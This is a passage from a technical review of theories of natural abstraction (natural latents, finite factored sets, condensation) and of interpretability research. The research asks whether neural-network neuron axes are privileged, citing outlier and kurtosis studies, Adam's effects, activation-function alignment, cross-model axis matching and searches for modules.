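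Even without recoding, different chunks can have different latents. If two pistons containing different gases push against each other, they have the same pressure but may have different temperatures. Pressure alone is then a natural latent between the pistons, while chunks within one piston share both pressure and temperature. Similarly, a wooden chair keeps the same shape over time, and all its parts share a position at any one moment. Wentworth and Lorell accept all of these latents, so the theory gives a family of them, each tied to certain parts of the world.

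The distance between chunks matters too. In a Markov chain with fast and slow changes, they expect the slow part of the state to be an approximate natural latent between an early state and a later one. The earlier four-state chain, which moved quickly within its blocks A and B but rarely between them, is an example. If we compare its state now with its state three steps later, the block label has a redundancy error of about 0.19 bits and a mediation error of less than 0.01. The other division, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, is exactly lumpable, but its label has a redundancy error close to the maximum of 1 bit. The slow division is therefore better by the agreement criterion, even though exact closure selects the other one. With a gap of 35 steps, however, the redundancy error for A and B rises to 0.81 bits, so the two states share little information about the block.

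Readers of the introduction also objected that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog. Wentworth and Lorell's alternative, *weak redundancy*, requires only that we can still recover the latent after leaving out any one chunk. They conceded in reply to the objection that this condition is too weak, since we can ignore far more than one atom and still recognise a dog. They would like a condition based on random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms, but the obvious version fails because XOR tricks can spread information so that every such sample contains it but no single part does. For many rolls of a die, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) turns weak redundancy into strong redundancy by merging the rolls into two or three large chunks, which again makes the grouping part of the method.

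### Finite factored sets

In Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, we start with a set of possible states and consider every variable that we could define on them, so we don't need a list of chunks or variables. A *factorisation* is a collection of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each factor always picks out exactly one state. For example, each of the three pairs of bits that can describe four states is a factorisation.

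We can count the factorisations of a larger set by arranging its states in grids. Eight states can fill a 2 × 4 grid in 8! ways, but reordering the two rows or the four columns doesn't change the factorisation, so there are 8!/(2! × 4!) = 840 factorisations into a two-valued and a four-valued factor. Eight states can also fill a 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which gives 8!/(2³ × 3!) = 840 factorisations into three bits. Adding the trivial factorisation gives the total of 1,681. Six states have 60 factorisations of the 2 × 3 kind and one trivial one.

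Probabilities narrow the choice, because the factors must be independent. Suppose two bits a and b have these probabilities:

| State (a, b) | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Let c = a XOR b. Of the three pairs of bits, only a and c are independent. They are both 1 with probability 0.04, which equals the product of their separate probabilities of being 1, 0.4 × 0.1. The bits a and b are both 1 with probability 0.36, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.168. For b and c, the corresponding figures are 0.06 and 0.042.

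Garrabrant uses factorisations to infer an order in time. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. In the example, we can picture b as a copy of a made by a device that makes an error one time in ten. The history of a contains only a, and the history of b contains a and c, so a comes before b.

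The conclusion about order holds even if the four states are a coarse-graining of a larger set with unknown factors. Since a and c are independent, assume that their histories have no factor in common. Together, b and c determine a, so every factor in a's history must belong to the history of b or of c. Since a's history shares no factor with c's, it lies entirely inside b's. The same argument puts c's history inside b's, so b's history is strictly larger than a's.

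The argument assumes that independence is never a coincidence. This fails if a is a fair coin, because b and c are then independent as well, and at least one of the two independences must be a coincidence. Both (a, c) and (b, c) fit the probabilities, so we cannot tell from the data whether a or b came first.

Regrouping has no effect here, because the second copy of s in the example with s, u and v adds no new states. There are eight however we divide or recode the data. If the three bits are fair coins, the eight states are equally likely and all 1,681 factorisations fit these probabilities. But if the bits are 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, only five fit: the three bits separately, the three ways of keeping one bit and merging the other two, and the trivial factorisation. Two observers who know these probabilities must therefore agree that the finest division is into s, u and v.

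The observers do have to agree on the set of states. If an observer of two bits also notices a rare fifth state, such as a broken sensor, the set has only its trivial factorisation. Treating the observed states as a coarse-graining of a larger set avoids this problem, but then the data may determine an order between variables without determining the whole factorisation.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, introduced in 2025, starts from a list of observed variables but does not require observers to sort them into chunks. Each latent is labeled with the observations it contributes to, and the latents that contribute to an observation must together be enough to reconstruct it. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains how to score such a model. The score for a set of observations is the sum of the conditional entropies of all the latents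 that contribute to at least one of them, where each latent is conditioned on the latents that contribute to all the same observations and others. This score is never less than the joint entropy of the observations in the set. A condensation is *perfect* if the two are equal for every set.

If the observations are X₁ = (s, u) and X₂ = (s, v), three possible models have these costs in bits:

| Model | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both |
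|---|---|---|---|
| shared latent s, private latents u and v | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| one shared latent (s, u, v) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| private latents (s, u) and (s, v) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *lowest possible cost* | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The second model stores everything efficiently, but someone interested only in X₁ has to retrieve v as well. The third model stores s twice. Only the first is perfect. *Condensation and Relevance* similarly describes ordinary compression as mixing all the information together, and condensation as sorting it into separate pieces so that a typical question needs only a few of them.

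By the agreement theorem, any two perfect condensations of the same observations match, but their individual latents need not. In the example, we could replace the private latent u with u XOR s. This uses the same number of bits, and we can still reconstruct X₁ because s is also available. The bits u and u XOR s do not determine each other, but the pairs (s, u) and (s, u XOR s) do. In general, the match is between combinations, each made up of a latent and all the latents of wider reach above it. Eisenstat treats this combination as the concept.

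Natural latents are a special case of condensation. We can build a condensation from a natural latent over some observations by making it the latent that contributes to all of them and giving each observation a private latent for the rest of its information. The summary also derives a weak natural latent from a condensation for any chosen set of observations, so a single condensation can yield many.

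Condensation handles regrouping better than natural latents do, because nobody has to choose chunks. If we treat the four bits s, u, s and v as separate observations, a perfect condensation assigns s to the first and third and gives u and v private latents. Recoding is still a problem, because replacing the third bit with t changes the observations to s, u, u and v, and the shared latent to u. Two observers are therefore sure to agree only if they start from the same observed variables, whereas Garrabrant's theory needs only the same states and probabilities.

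Some data have no perfect condensation, which requires every latent to be a function of each observation it contributes to. Suppose the observations are two independent fair bits, a and b, and their XOR, c. Any two of these are independent, so a latent shared between them would have to be constant. If we use only private latents, they take 3 bits in total, although the data contain only 2. If we instead use a and b as the latents and reconstruct c from both, describing c alone takes 2 bits when it should take 1. We could also use (a, c) or (b, c), and the scores give no reason to prefer one pair.

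Approximate condensations are more common than perfect ones. The summary gives an example of 36 points in a plane that form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from the earlier ones scores well for some sets of points and badly for most. A model that generates all the points from a single vector scores well only for the whole set. A model with separate latents for cluster centres, group centres and cluster shape scores fairly well for most sets. Its scores are not perfect because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre. Eisenstat's general theorem covers imperfect cases, where a slightly larger collection of latents in one model nearly determines a given concept in the other. The error grows with the extent to which the models violate the independence relations of a perfect condensation.

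In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes what observers could agree on under weaker conditions. He expects the latents of two models to match one to one if each latent is nearly recoverable from enough of its observations and different latents contribute to clearly different sets of observations. Without the second condition, he expects only that a few latents in one model will determine each latent in the other. He says such theorems are provable but does not state them in full. His example uses observations that are sums of rolls of biased dice, and he wants less artificial ones.

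A random walk shows why the weaker kind of agreement may be the most we can expect. At each step, a walker moves one unit left or right at random. Once we know the walker's position halfway through, the first and second halves are independent, so that position is a useful latent. We can then cut each half in two and continue. But the independence holds exactly wherever we cut, so the cuts need not fall in the middle. An observer who cuts a walk of 1,000 steps at step 500 and another who cuts it at step 450 will have different latents. A few of one observer's positions will give a good estimate of any position the other uses at a similar scale, but the positions don't match one-to-one. Eisenstat expects similar difficulties in the Ising model near its critical temperature, where regions of matching spins contain smaller islands at every scale. Physicists describe such systems with coarse-grained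 variables, and he leaves open how closely two schemes for choosing these variables must agree.

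## Are the neuron axes special? Training experiments and comparisons across models

Two observers of a trained neural network usually start from the same variables, the neuron activations, because the software stores one number for each neuron. Sharing these variables is convenient, but it doesn't show that they divide the network correctly. The case for the neuron axes would be stronger if training reliably gave them properties that other directions lack. Some researchers test this by changing how they train a network. Others rotate the activations of trained networks and compare the original axes with the rotated ones.

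The dispute predates today's language models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined the images that most strongly activated each neuron in a layer of an image classifier, then did the same for random directions in that layer. Both gave sets of images with recognisable themes, and the researchers concluded that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

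Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion. They marked the regions of each image where a neuron responded strongly and compared them with regions that people had labelled as particular objects, textures or colours. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its regions overlapped enough with the regions labelled as that concept. Randomly rotating a layer of 256 neurons reduced the number of concepts that had a detector by 80%, although the rotated layer contained exactly the same information.

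These tests set different standards. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars. Their sum is highest for images that contain both, so its top images have an obvious theme, and Szegedy and colleagues would count it as interpretable. But the sum is also high for dogs without cars and for cars without dogs. If dogs and cars cover equal areas and rarely appear together, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) between the regions where the sum is high and the dog regions is only about a half, compared with 1 for the dog neuron. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons mixes all of them, so its overlap with any one concept is usually much smaller.

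Both findings can therefore be true. People are good at seeing a theme in a few extreme cases, even when the direction also responds to many other things. Bau and colleagues' test detects those other responses, but it can only find concepts on its list.

### Outliers in the residual stream

In a transformer's residual stream, the neuron axes should have no special role, because the neighbouring weights can cancel any rotation. If feature directions were random, a feature in a stream with d coordinates would contribute about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, or 2.8% when d is 1,280. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate.

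*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. The paper counted a value as an outlier if its size was greater than 6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier over about 131,000 tokens (words and word fragments).

They also measured kurtosis, which doesn't require a threshold. Independent component analysis computes kurtosis across many data points for one variable, but here they computed it across the coordinates of one activation vector. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has a kurtosis of 4, and a rotation can turn it into (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a kurtosis of 1. In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look like samples from a Gaussian, so their kurtosis is close to 3, as is that of a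 sum of many features in random directions.

The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3 in the neuron axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the neuron axes were special in this model. However, a kurtosis of 3 in the neuron axes does not prove that they are arbitrary, because the features themselves might have Gaussian values.

Elhage and colleagues then tested several possible causes. LayerNorm depends on the choice of axes, so they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that treats all axes alike. The new model performed just as well and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails, which ruled out normalisation as a cause.

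Another possible cause of the special axes was floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision. Adding large and small numbers loses precision, so a network might do better if it kept large features in separate coordinates. To test this, researchers rotated the trained model and adjusted its weights to compensate. The loss (the model's prediction error) was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random starting weights. The model therefore did not need its original axes to make accurate predictions.

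To test whether precision mattered during training, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers worked in one set of axes and the stream used another. The other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the layers' axes |
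|---|---|---|
| Standard | far above 3 | far above 3 (the same axes) |
| One shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | similar to the standard model |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

Both rotated models performed as well as the standard one, which makes limited precision an unlikely cause. The shared rotation also shows that outliers appear in the axes where the layers compute, even if the stream uses different ones. With independent rotations the effect almost disappears, so it seems to depend on many layers using the same axes.

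### Adam and gradient descent

The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the algorithm that most developers of language models use to update the weights during training. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has been. Because Adam does this separately for each coordinate, the result depends on the choice of axes.

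An example with two weights shows how Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step has the same size for both weights, so it is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, storing the weights as a scaled sum and difference, the gradient becomes (2.83, 1.41). Adam's first step is again proportional to (1, 1), but in the rotated coordinates. Converted back to the original weights, (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0), so only the first weight changes. Ordinary gradient descent changes the original weights in proportion to (3, 1) with either set of axes.

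Elhage and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that Adam was responsible, because some unidentified mechanism could still be at work. A direct test is to train the same model with and without Adam. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed close to 0 throughout training with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, a method that doesn't depend on the axes. Both versions reached the same loss, but gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps.

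This comparison is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a small transformer. It leaves open whether other mechanisms become important in much larger models, where training without Adam would be very expensive. We also can't infer from high kurtosis what the unusual coordinates represent.

### Moving the axes of the activation function

The nonlinear activation function inside a layer may also cause training to favour particular directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested this by applying the activation function along axes other than the neuron axes. In the two-neuron example, we could apply tanh to s and d instead of h₁ and h₂, then convert the results back. The network would still store h₁ and h₂, but its activation function would act along the diagonals.

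Bird's networks were autoencoders, which compress an image into a small vector and then reconstruct the image from it. One had 24 neurons in its compressed layer and applied tanh along 48 directions, few of which coincided with a neuron axis. Bird trained with gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam, and left out normalisation and other components that might favour some axes. Bird also put no activation function immediately before the compressed layer, so that layer's activations could not simply have been squeezed towards certain directions by one.

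The measurement works like a rotating spotlight:

1. Choose two of the directions along which the activation function acts. Together they define a plane.
2. Turn a pointer through a full circle in this plane.
3. At each angle, count the fraction of activation vectors that lie within a cone around the pointer.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of directions.

Bird usually counted a vector if the cosine of its angle to the pointer was at least 0.9, meaning it lay within about 26 degrees of the pointer. If activations cluster around the function's axes, the count rises whenever the pointer passes one.

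The counts were close to zero at every angle before training, but afterwards they rose and fell with the angle, following the axes of the activation function. In a smaller network, Bird compared these axes with random directions and with the neuron axes. Only the activation function's axes gave a clear signal. The neuron axes gave one small peak, which Bird attributed either to chance alignment with one of the function's axes or to a few atypical activations.

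Since the nonlinear function was the only part of the network that treated some directions differently from others, it must have caused the alignment. Ordinary networks apply the function to each neuron separately, which would explain why researchers often find alignment with neurons. The neuron axes would then be special because of a design choice.

The alignment was uneven, with the count peaking at about 90% of the dataset in some planes and staying near zero in many others. When Bird arranged the function's axes like the corners of a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron to higher dimensions), activations consistently pointed away from the axes. So an axis can be special because activations avoid it or because they cluster around it.

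Bird also looked for directions that represented single concepts. In one network trained on small photographs, activations along one of the function's axes were strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses. Bird interpreted this direction as distinguishing woodland scenes from sky and water. Another axis seemed to respond to eyes, or to headlights that resembled them. These examples were hand-picked, their labels are subjective, and other axes showed no such pattern, so the evidence for what the axes represent is much weaker than the evidence for the clustering.

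Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether the choice of axes affects performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching a reference network's axes and others for differing from them. For every layer tested, the networks that matched the reference were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

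They concluded that privileged axes help when a network has nonlinear activation functions. But their alignment score measures similarity in the whole population of neurons as well as in individual neurons. A network rewarded for a high score may therefore learn a useful representation from the reference, whatever axes it uses, while a network penalised for similarity has to avoid that representation. Training a third group of networks to match a rotated copy of the reference would help separate the effect of the axes from the effect of the representation.

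### When the data make neurons specialise

Even if a network favours its neuron axes, each neuron might carry one variable or mix several. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out which of these uses less energy. They considered a set of *sources*, the variables that a network has to represent, and a linear autoencoder with activity z:

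z = W_in s + b_in, where z ≥ 0, and s = W_out z + b_out

Here s is the vector of sources. The network must reconstruct the sources perfectly and, like biological neurons, can't have negative firing rates. Among all networks that meet these conditions, the best one minimises

average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The first term penalizes activity and the second penalizes the weights. Dorrell and colleagues call the representation modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

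Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Two modular neurons could have the activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where the added 1 is the smallest baseline that keeps each activity from going negative. Each neuron's average squared activity is 2, for a total of 4. Two mixed neurons could instead represent (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each of these can fall to −√2, so both neurons need a baseline of √2. Each neuron's average squared activity is then 3, for a total of 6.

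If only one source is nonzero at a time, the possible values of (s₁, s₂) are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The modular neurons still need a baseline of 1, and their total activity penalty is 3. The mixed combinations never fall below −0.71, so a baseline of 0.71 is enough and the total is only 2. The weight penalty is the same in both designs, because a rotation doesn't change the weights' total squared size.

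| Combinations of the sources | Cost of modular neurons | Cost of mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All four of (±1, ±1), equally common | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but s₁ and s₂ match 90% of the time | 4 | 6 |
| Only (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), equally common | 3 | 2 |

In the second row the sources are strongly correlated, but the modular design is still more efficient. The modular design is best whenever every combination of the two sources' extreme values occurs, even if some combinations are rare. Dorrell and colleagues call this condition range independence.

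Their general condition also covers datasets where some combinations are missing. After subtracting the averages, and choosing each source's sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest, form the matrix

F = [[m₁², −c], [−c, m₂²]]

where m₁ and m₂ are the lowest values of the sources and c is the average of their product. If F is positive definite, the equation yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 describes an ellipse. The best representation is modular exactly when this ellipse fits inside the convex hull of the data, the shape that a rubber band would make around the points.

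For uncorrelated sources with lowest values of −1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the square with corners at (±1, ±1), but not inside the diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The circle still fits if small corners are cut off the square to make an octagon with corners at (±1, ±0.5) and (±0.5, ±1), but not if the octagon's corners are at (±1, ±0.3) and (±0.3, ±1). The best representation can change abruptly. In one experiment by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point changed it from modular to mixed.

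The theory can predict which variables the neurons will separate, but whether we call the result modular depends on which variables we chose as sources. In the diamond example, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 each equal 0.71 or −0.71, and all four combinations are equally common. An analyst who treated these two quantities as the sources would say that the same network had one neuron for each source.

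Nonlinear networks behaved in a broadly similar way. In one task, a network had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where the pixel lay within that region. With the constraints on activity and weights in place, separate neurons represented the two answers. Neurons mixed the answers much more when extreme combinations of answers were removed from the training data than when the answers were correlated but all the extreme combinations were kept.

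Range independence may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around, had conflicting results. In one experiment, rewards rotated the cells' firing patterns, but the cells still represented only position. In the other, the patterns shifted towards the rewards, so the cells mixed position with reward. The first experiment included periods with randomly placed rewards, while the second used fixed reward locations, which made some combinations of position and reward impossible. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks in simulated rooms and found that the networks represented position and reward separately until every room had fixed reward locations.

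The same work shows how a modular neuron can look mixed. Suppose an animal tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and each neuron represents only one object. A researcher who knows about only two of the objects will find that neurons for the third respond to the other two. These neurons seem to mix two variables because the researcher's analysis omits the variable they represent.

The exact theorem applies only to linear networks that reconstruct their sources perfectly. Requiring perfect reconstruction gives very rare combinations of source values as much influence as common ones. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed a trade-off between accuracy and energy, very rare combinations no longer affected the best network. They also showed that range matters for other measures of energy and for sources with several dimensions, but the conditions they gave are less complete than those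 for the basic case.

### Axes that recur and axes that carry meaning

Controlled training can show why a network favours certain axes. Researchers compare existing models to find out whether networks trained for other purposes favour similar ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that people often combine. An axis *recurs* if independently trained systems have similar axes. An axis *carries meaning* if it matches a property that people can name, such as whether a word is pleasant.

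A neuron can have a counterpart in another model without matching a known concept, and the reverse is also possible. Two models could both have a neuron that responds to a statistical pattern we have no name for, and one model might have a clear neuron for pleasant words that no other model shares. Kurtosis measures neither property, because a coordinate can have extreme values without resembling anything in another model or matching a known concept.

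They studied 12 language models from six families, including several sizes of GPT-2 and models based on Mamba, an architecture that isn't a transformer. To compare two systems, they used the following score:

1. For each unit in the target system, find the single axis of the model whose activity correlates most strongly with it on a training set. Negative correlations count as matches too.
2. Measure the correlation between the matched pair on new sentences or words.
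3. Average the results over all target units.

They repeated this after random rotations of the model's residual stream. A measure based only on the distances between activation vectors wouldn't change. If the matching score falls, the original axes must contain information that those distances do not.

A test of recurrence compared Pythia-160M, a small model, with other models on 627 sentences. The average score was 0.27 in the neuron axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The difference was positive for all 12 pairs. A second copy of Pythia-160M, trained from a different random start, scored higher, at 0.30, but rotation reduced its score by a similar amount.

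The effect is very consistent but small. More than 90% of the matching score remains after a random rotation, so most of the agreement between these models doesn't depend on their neuron axes. A score of 0.27 is also far below 1, the score the models would get if every unit had an exact counterpart.

To avoid false matches, the researchers left out the first token of each sentence, and the last token if it was punctuation or a special symbol. These tokens often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others, and including them inflated the scores.

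The comparison with human brains used scans of people reading the same sentences. The researchers focused on the voxels (small volumes of the brain) in language areas that responded most reliably. Rotating the models reduced the average score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The average score fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

Noise in the scans keeps these correlations low. A voxel also combines the activity of many neurons, so this test compares single axes in a model with local averages in a brain. The correlations are evidence that some patterns recur across very different systems, but the test can't match a neuron in a model to a neuron in a person.

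To test for meaning, de Varda and colleagues compared individual axes with labels and ratings that people had assigned to words and sentences. They also used gradient descent to search for the rotation that gave the highest score. One search looked for a single rotation that would work for all the features at once:

| Feature | Advantage of neuron axes over random rotations | Models with an advantage | Score of the best shared rotation |
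|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Ratings for the senses, such as sight and touch | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotional ratings, such as pleasantness | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

For every feature and every model, the best rotation did better than the neuron axes, usually by a wide margin. The neuron axes carry more nameable information than random axes, but much of what an analyst could read from a single direction isn't aligned with a neuron.

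The shared rotation was nearly as good as a separate rotation for each feature, with differences of at most 0.015. This doesn't establish a single correct set of axes, because the features contain only 23 labels and ratings in total, and even the smallest models have 768 coordinates in their residual stream. A rotation can point one axis at each target and leave more than 700 axes almost unconstrained. An analyst with a different list of features could choose another rotation.

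For the brain comparisons, the gap between the neuron axes and the best rotation was smaller. With all the voxels in the language areas, the scores were:

| Experiment | Random rotation | Neuron axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the neuron axes are a little over a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one found. The search started from the neuron axes and fitted the target data directly, so another search might find a better rotation. De Varda and colleagues call the neuron axes "partially canonical", meaning they are neither arbitrary nor the best possible choice.

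The advantage over random rotations appeared at all four depths and for all eight kinds of target. The average difference was positive in all 32 cases and statistically significant in 28. But in the brain experiment with 243 sentences, the effect became marginal when the researchers counted only positive correlations as matches. They traced this to the later layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all the units varied together along one shared direction.

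### When the preference appears

To test whether the preference comes from training, de Varda and colleagues followed Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 29 points during training, they compared two models of the same size that started from different random weights and saw the data in different orders.

Before training, the neuron axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over random rotations, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the average advantage had grown to 0.014, with increases in all five model sizes. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The advantage is therefore mostly learned, although the architecture may make a small contribution.

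The advantage grew even when the overall match between models got worse. In every model size except the smallest, the matching score peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. But in the two largest sizes, a measure based only on distances between activations rose throughout training, which means the overall arrangement of activations became more similar across models even though individual units matched less well than at their peak.

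Adam might explain why units in the residual stream match across models. The transformer's inner layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, which could lead different models to develop similar neurons in those layers. Adam adjusts each output weight separately, which might cause a few of these neurons to provide most of the input to one coordinate of the stream. That coordinate would then respond to similar things in different models. De Varda and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. Researchers could test it by comparing models trained with and without Adam and measuring recurrence as well as kurtosis.

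Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had already used the same kind of matching for vision and hearing in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes between people, between artificial networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and artificial networks that dealt with the same sense. These axes also had practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons and less wiring. According to de Varda and colleagues, the neuron axes in vision and hearing are much closer to the best rotation than in language models.

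De Varda and colleagues think that language might require more mixing, because one vector has to represent grammar, meaning and much else at once. But the architectures also differ, since many vision networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit and the residual stream of a language model has none. Testing the neurons inside a language model's layers would give a fairer comparison. If they came close to the best rotation too, the difference would have more to do with architecture than with language.

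Two models may share axes because their developers made the same choices, which limits recurrence as evidence. Language models learn from similar kinds of text, and developers often use similar architectures and training methods. Agreement between models and brains is harder to explain by shared choices, but those correlations are much weaker.

### From an unusual axis to a module

Outliers and matching axes are consistent with the argument that we can rotate the residual stream. Training can produce weights that favor particular axes, even though a transformer could compute the same function with those axes rotated. Elhage and colleagues found that one model's activations had heavy tails in the original axes, yet rotating its residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate left its predictions practically unchanged.

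Suppose someone rotates a trained language model in this way and shares only the rotated copy. The copy gives the same outputs, but its coordinates now have a kurtosis close to 3 and match another model's units no better than random axes do. The special directions still exist in its activations, but they no longer lie along the coordinate axes. An analyst who knew nothing about the rotation could in principle search for them by checking which directions have heavy-tailed activations. Applying the same rotation to the neurons inside a ReLU layer would change the model's outputs.

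Even when an axis is special, it may not be a module, because its correlation with a concept doesn't measure how strongly the parts of the network interact. A neuron could match a concept perfectly and still feed into every calculation in the next layer. Silencing it would then damage many tasks, including ones unrelated to the concept.

One result in the language-model study comes closer to a test of modularity. de Varda and colleagues trained simple linear readouts to predict linguistic features from a model's activations. In every model, the readouts relied more heavily on a few units in the neuron axes than they did after random rotations. If a model's own layers worked the same way, different tasks might interfere less with each other. But the researchers fitted these readouts themselves, so the model's layers may combine the units differently. They also note that they did not test whether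 such readouts reduce interference.

Tests of single axes can also miss modules made of whole neurons. Suppose task A uses the sum and difference of neurons 1 and 2, and task B uses the sum and difference of neurons 3 and 4. Each of these four quantities matches a rotated direction better than any single neuron. Silencing neurons 1 and 2 together harms only task A, and silencing neurons 3 and 4 together harms only task B. The boundary between the modules therefore follows the neuron axes, even though the best directions inside each module do not. In other networks the boundary itself may be rotated, as Saha and colleagues found when they silenced subspaces of their tanh network.

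## Searching for modules in rotated directions, and the risk of finding them everywhere

When two modules align with the neuron axes, an analyst can find them by sorting neurons into groups. Early searches for modules in trained networks worked this way, and their results depended on how researchers measured the connection between two neurons.

### Sorting neurons into groups

Filan and colleagues used the weights in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They drew each network as a graph with neurons as nodes, and gave the edge between two neurons the absolute value of the weight that connects them. They scored a division into groups X₁, X₂ and so on by

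n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total edge weight at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the group. A low n-cut means a modular network. For two triangles joined by a single edge, one edge leaves each group and each group's volume is 7, so the n-cut is 2/7, or about 0.29.

They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on small images, removed 90% of the weights, and clustered the neurons into four groups. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered each shuffled copy. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies, meaning they were more modular. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on photographs. Five of the networks trained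 on photographs were less modular than all of their copies.

The differences were small. The clothing networks averaged an n-cut of 1.88, compared with 1.99 for their shuffled copies, and Filan and colleagues described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". They also found that all the networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 random images had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, while most networks that failed to learn such labels did not.

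The n-cut also depends on the scale of each ReLU neuron, which we can change without affecting the network's function. Suppose a neuron has an incoming edge of weight 1 from its own group and an outgoing edge of weight 1 to another group. If we make its activation 10 times larger and adjust the weights to compensate, the incoming edge's weight becomes 10 and the outgoing edge's becomes 0.1. The n-cut falls, so the network looks more modular.

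Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead grouped neurons by function. They trained 249 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, on handwritten digits and compared four ways to measure whether two neurons have similar functions. The two upstream measures are based on whether the neurons' activities vary together across images and whether the neurons are sensitive to the same pixels. The two downstream measures are based on whether the neurons affect the same outputs and whether one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activity. They used each measure with and without normalisation, making eight in total, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q under each.

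The upstream measures usually gave similar groups, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups agreed little with the downstream groups. A network with four neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond to input x₁ and neurons 3 and 4 respond to x₂, while neurons 1 and 3 affect output y₁ and neurons 2 and 4 affect y₂. Grouping the neurons by input gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, but grouping them by output gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. So choosing the neurons as variables does not determine a single division into modules.

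Lange and colleagues had expected all their measures to agree. They had also expected dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, dropout raised Q more than the other training methods they tried, because neurons in the same group became near copies of one another. It had also lowered the n-cut in the 2020 experiments. A high score can therefore come from redundancy, without any division of labour between the groups.

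### Searching over directions

Saha and colleagues search over changes of basis instead of groups of neurons. They replace the network's state h with z = Qh, and divide the new coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. They allow three classes of map, each of which contains the one before it:

- *Permutations* only reorder the neurons.
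- *Rotations* can also mix the neurons' activations.
- *Bounded invertible maps* can also stretch and slant the axes, up to a limit on the *condition number*, the ratio between the map's greatest and smallest stretching factors. A rotation has a condition number of 1.

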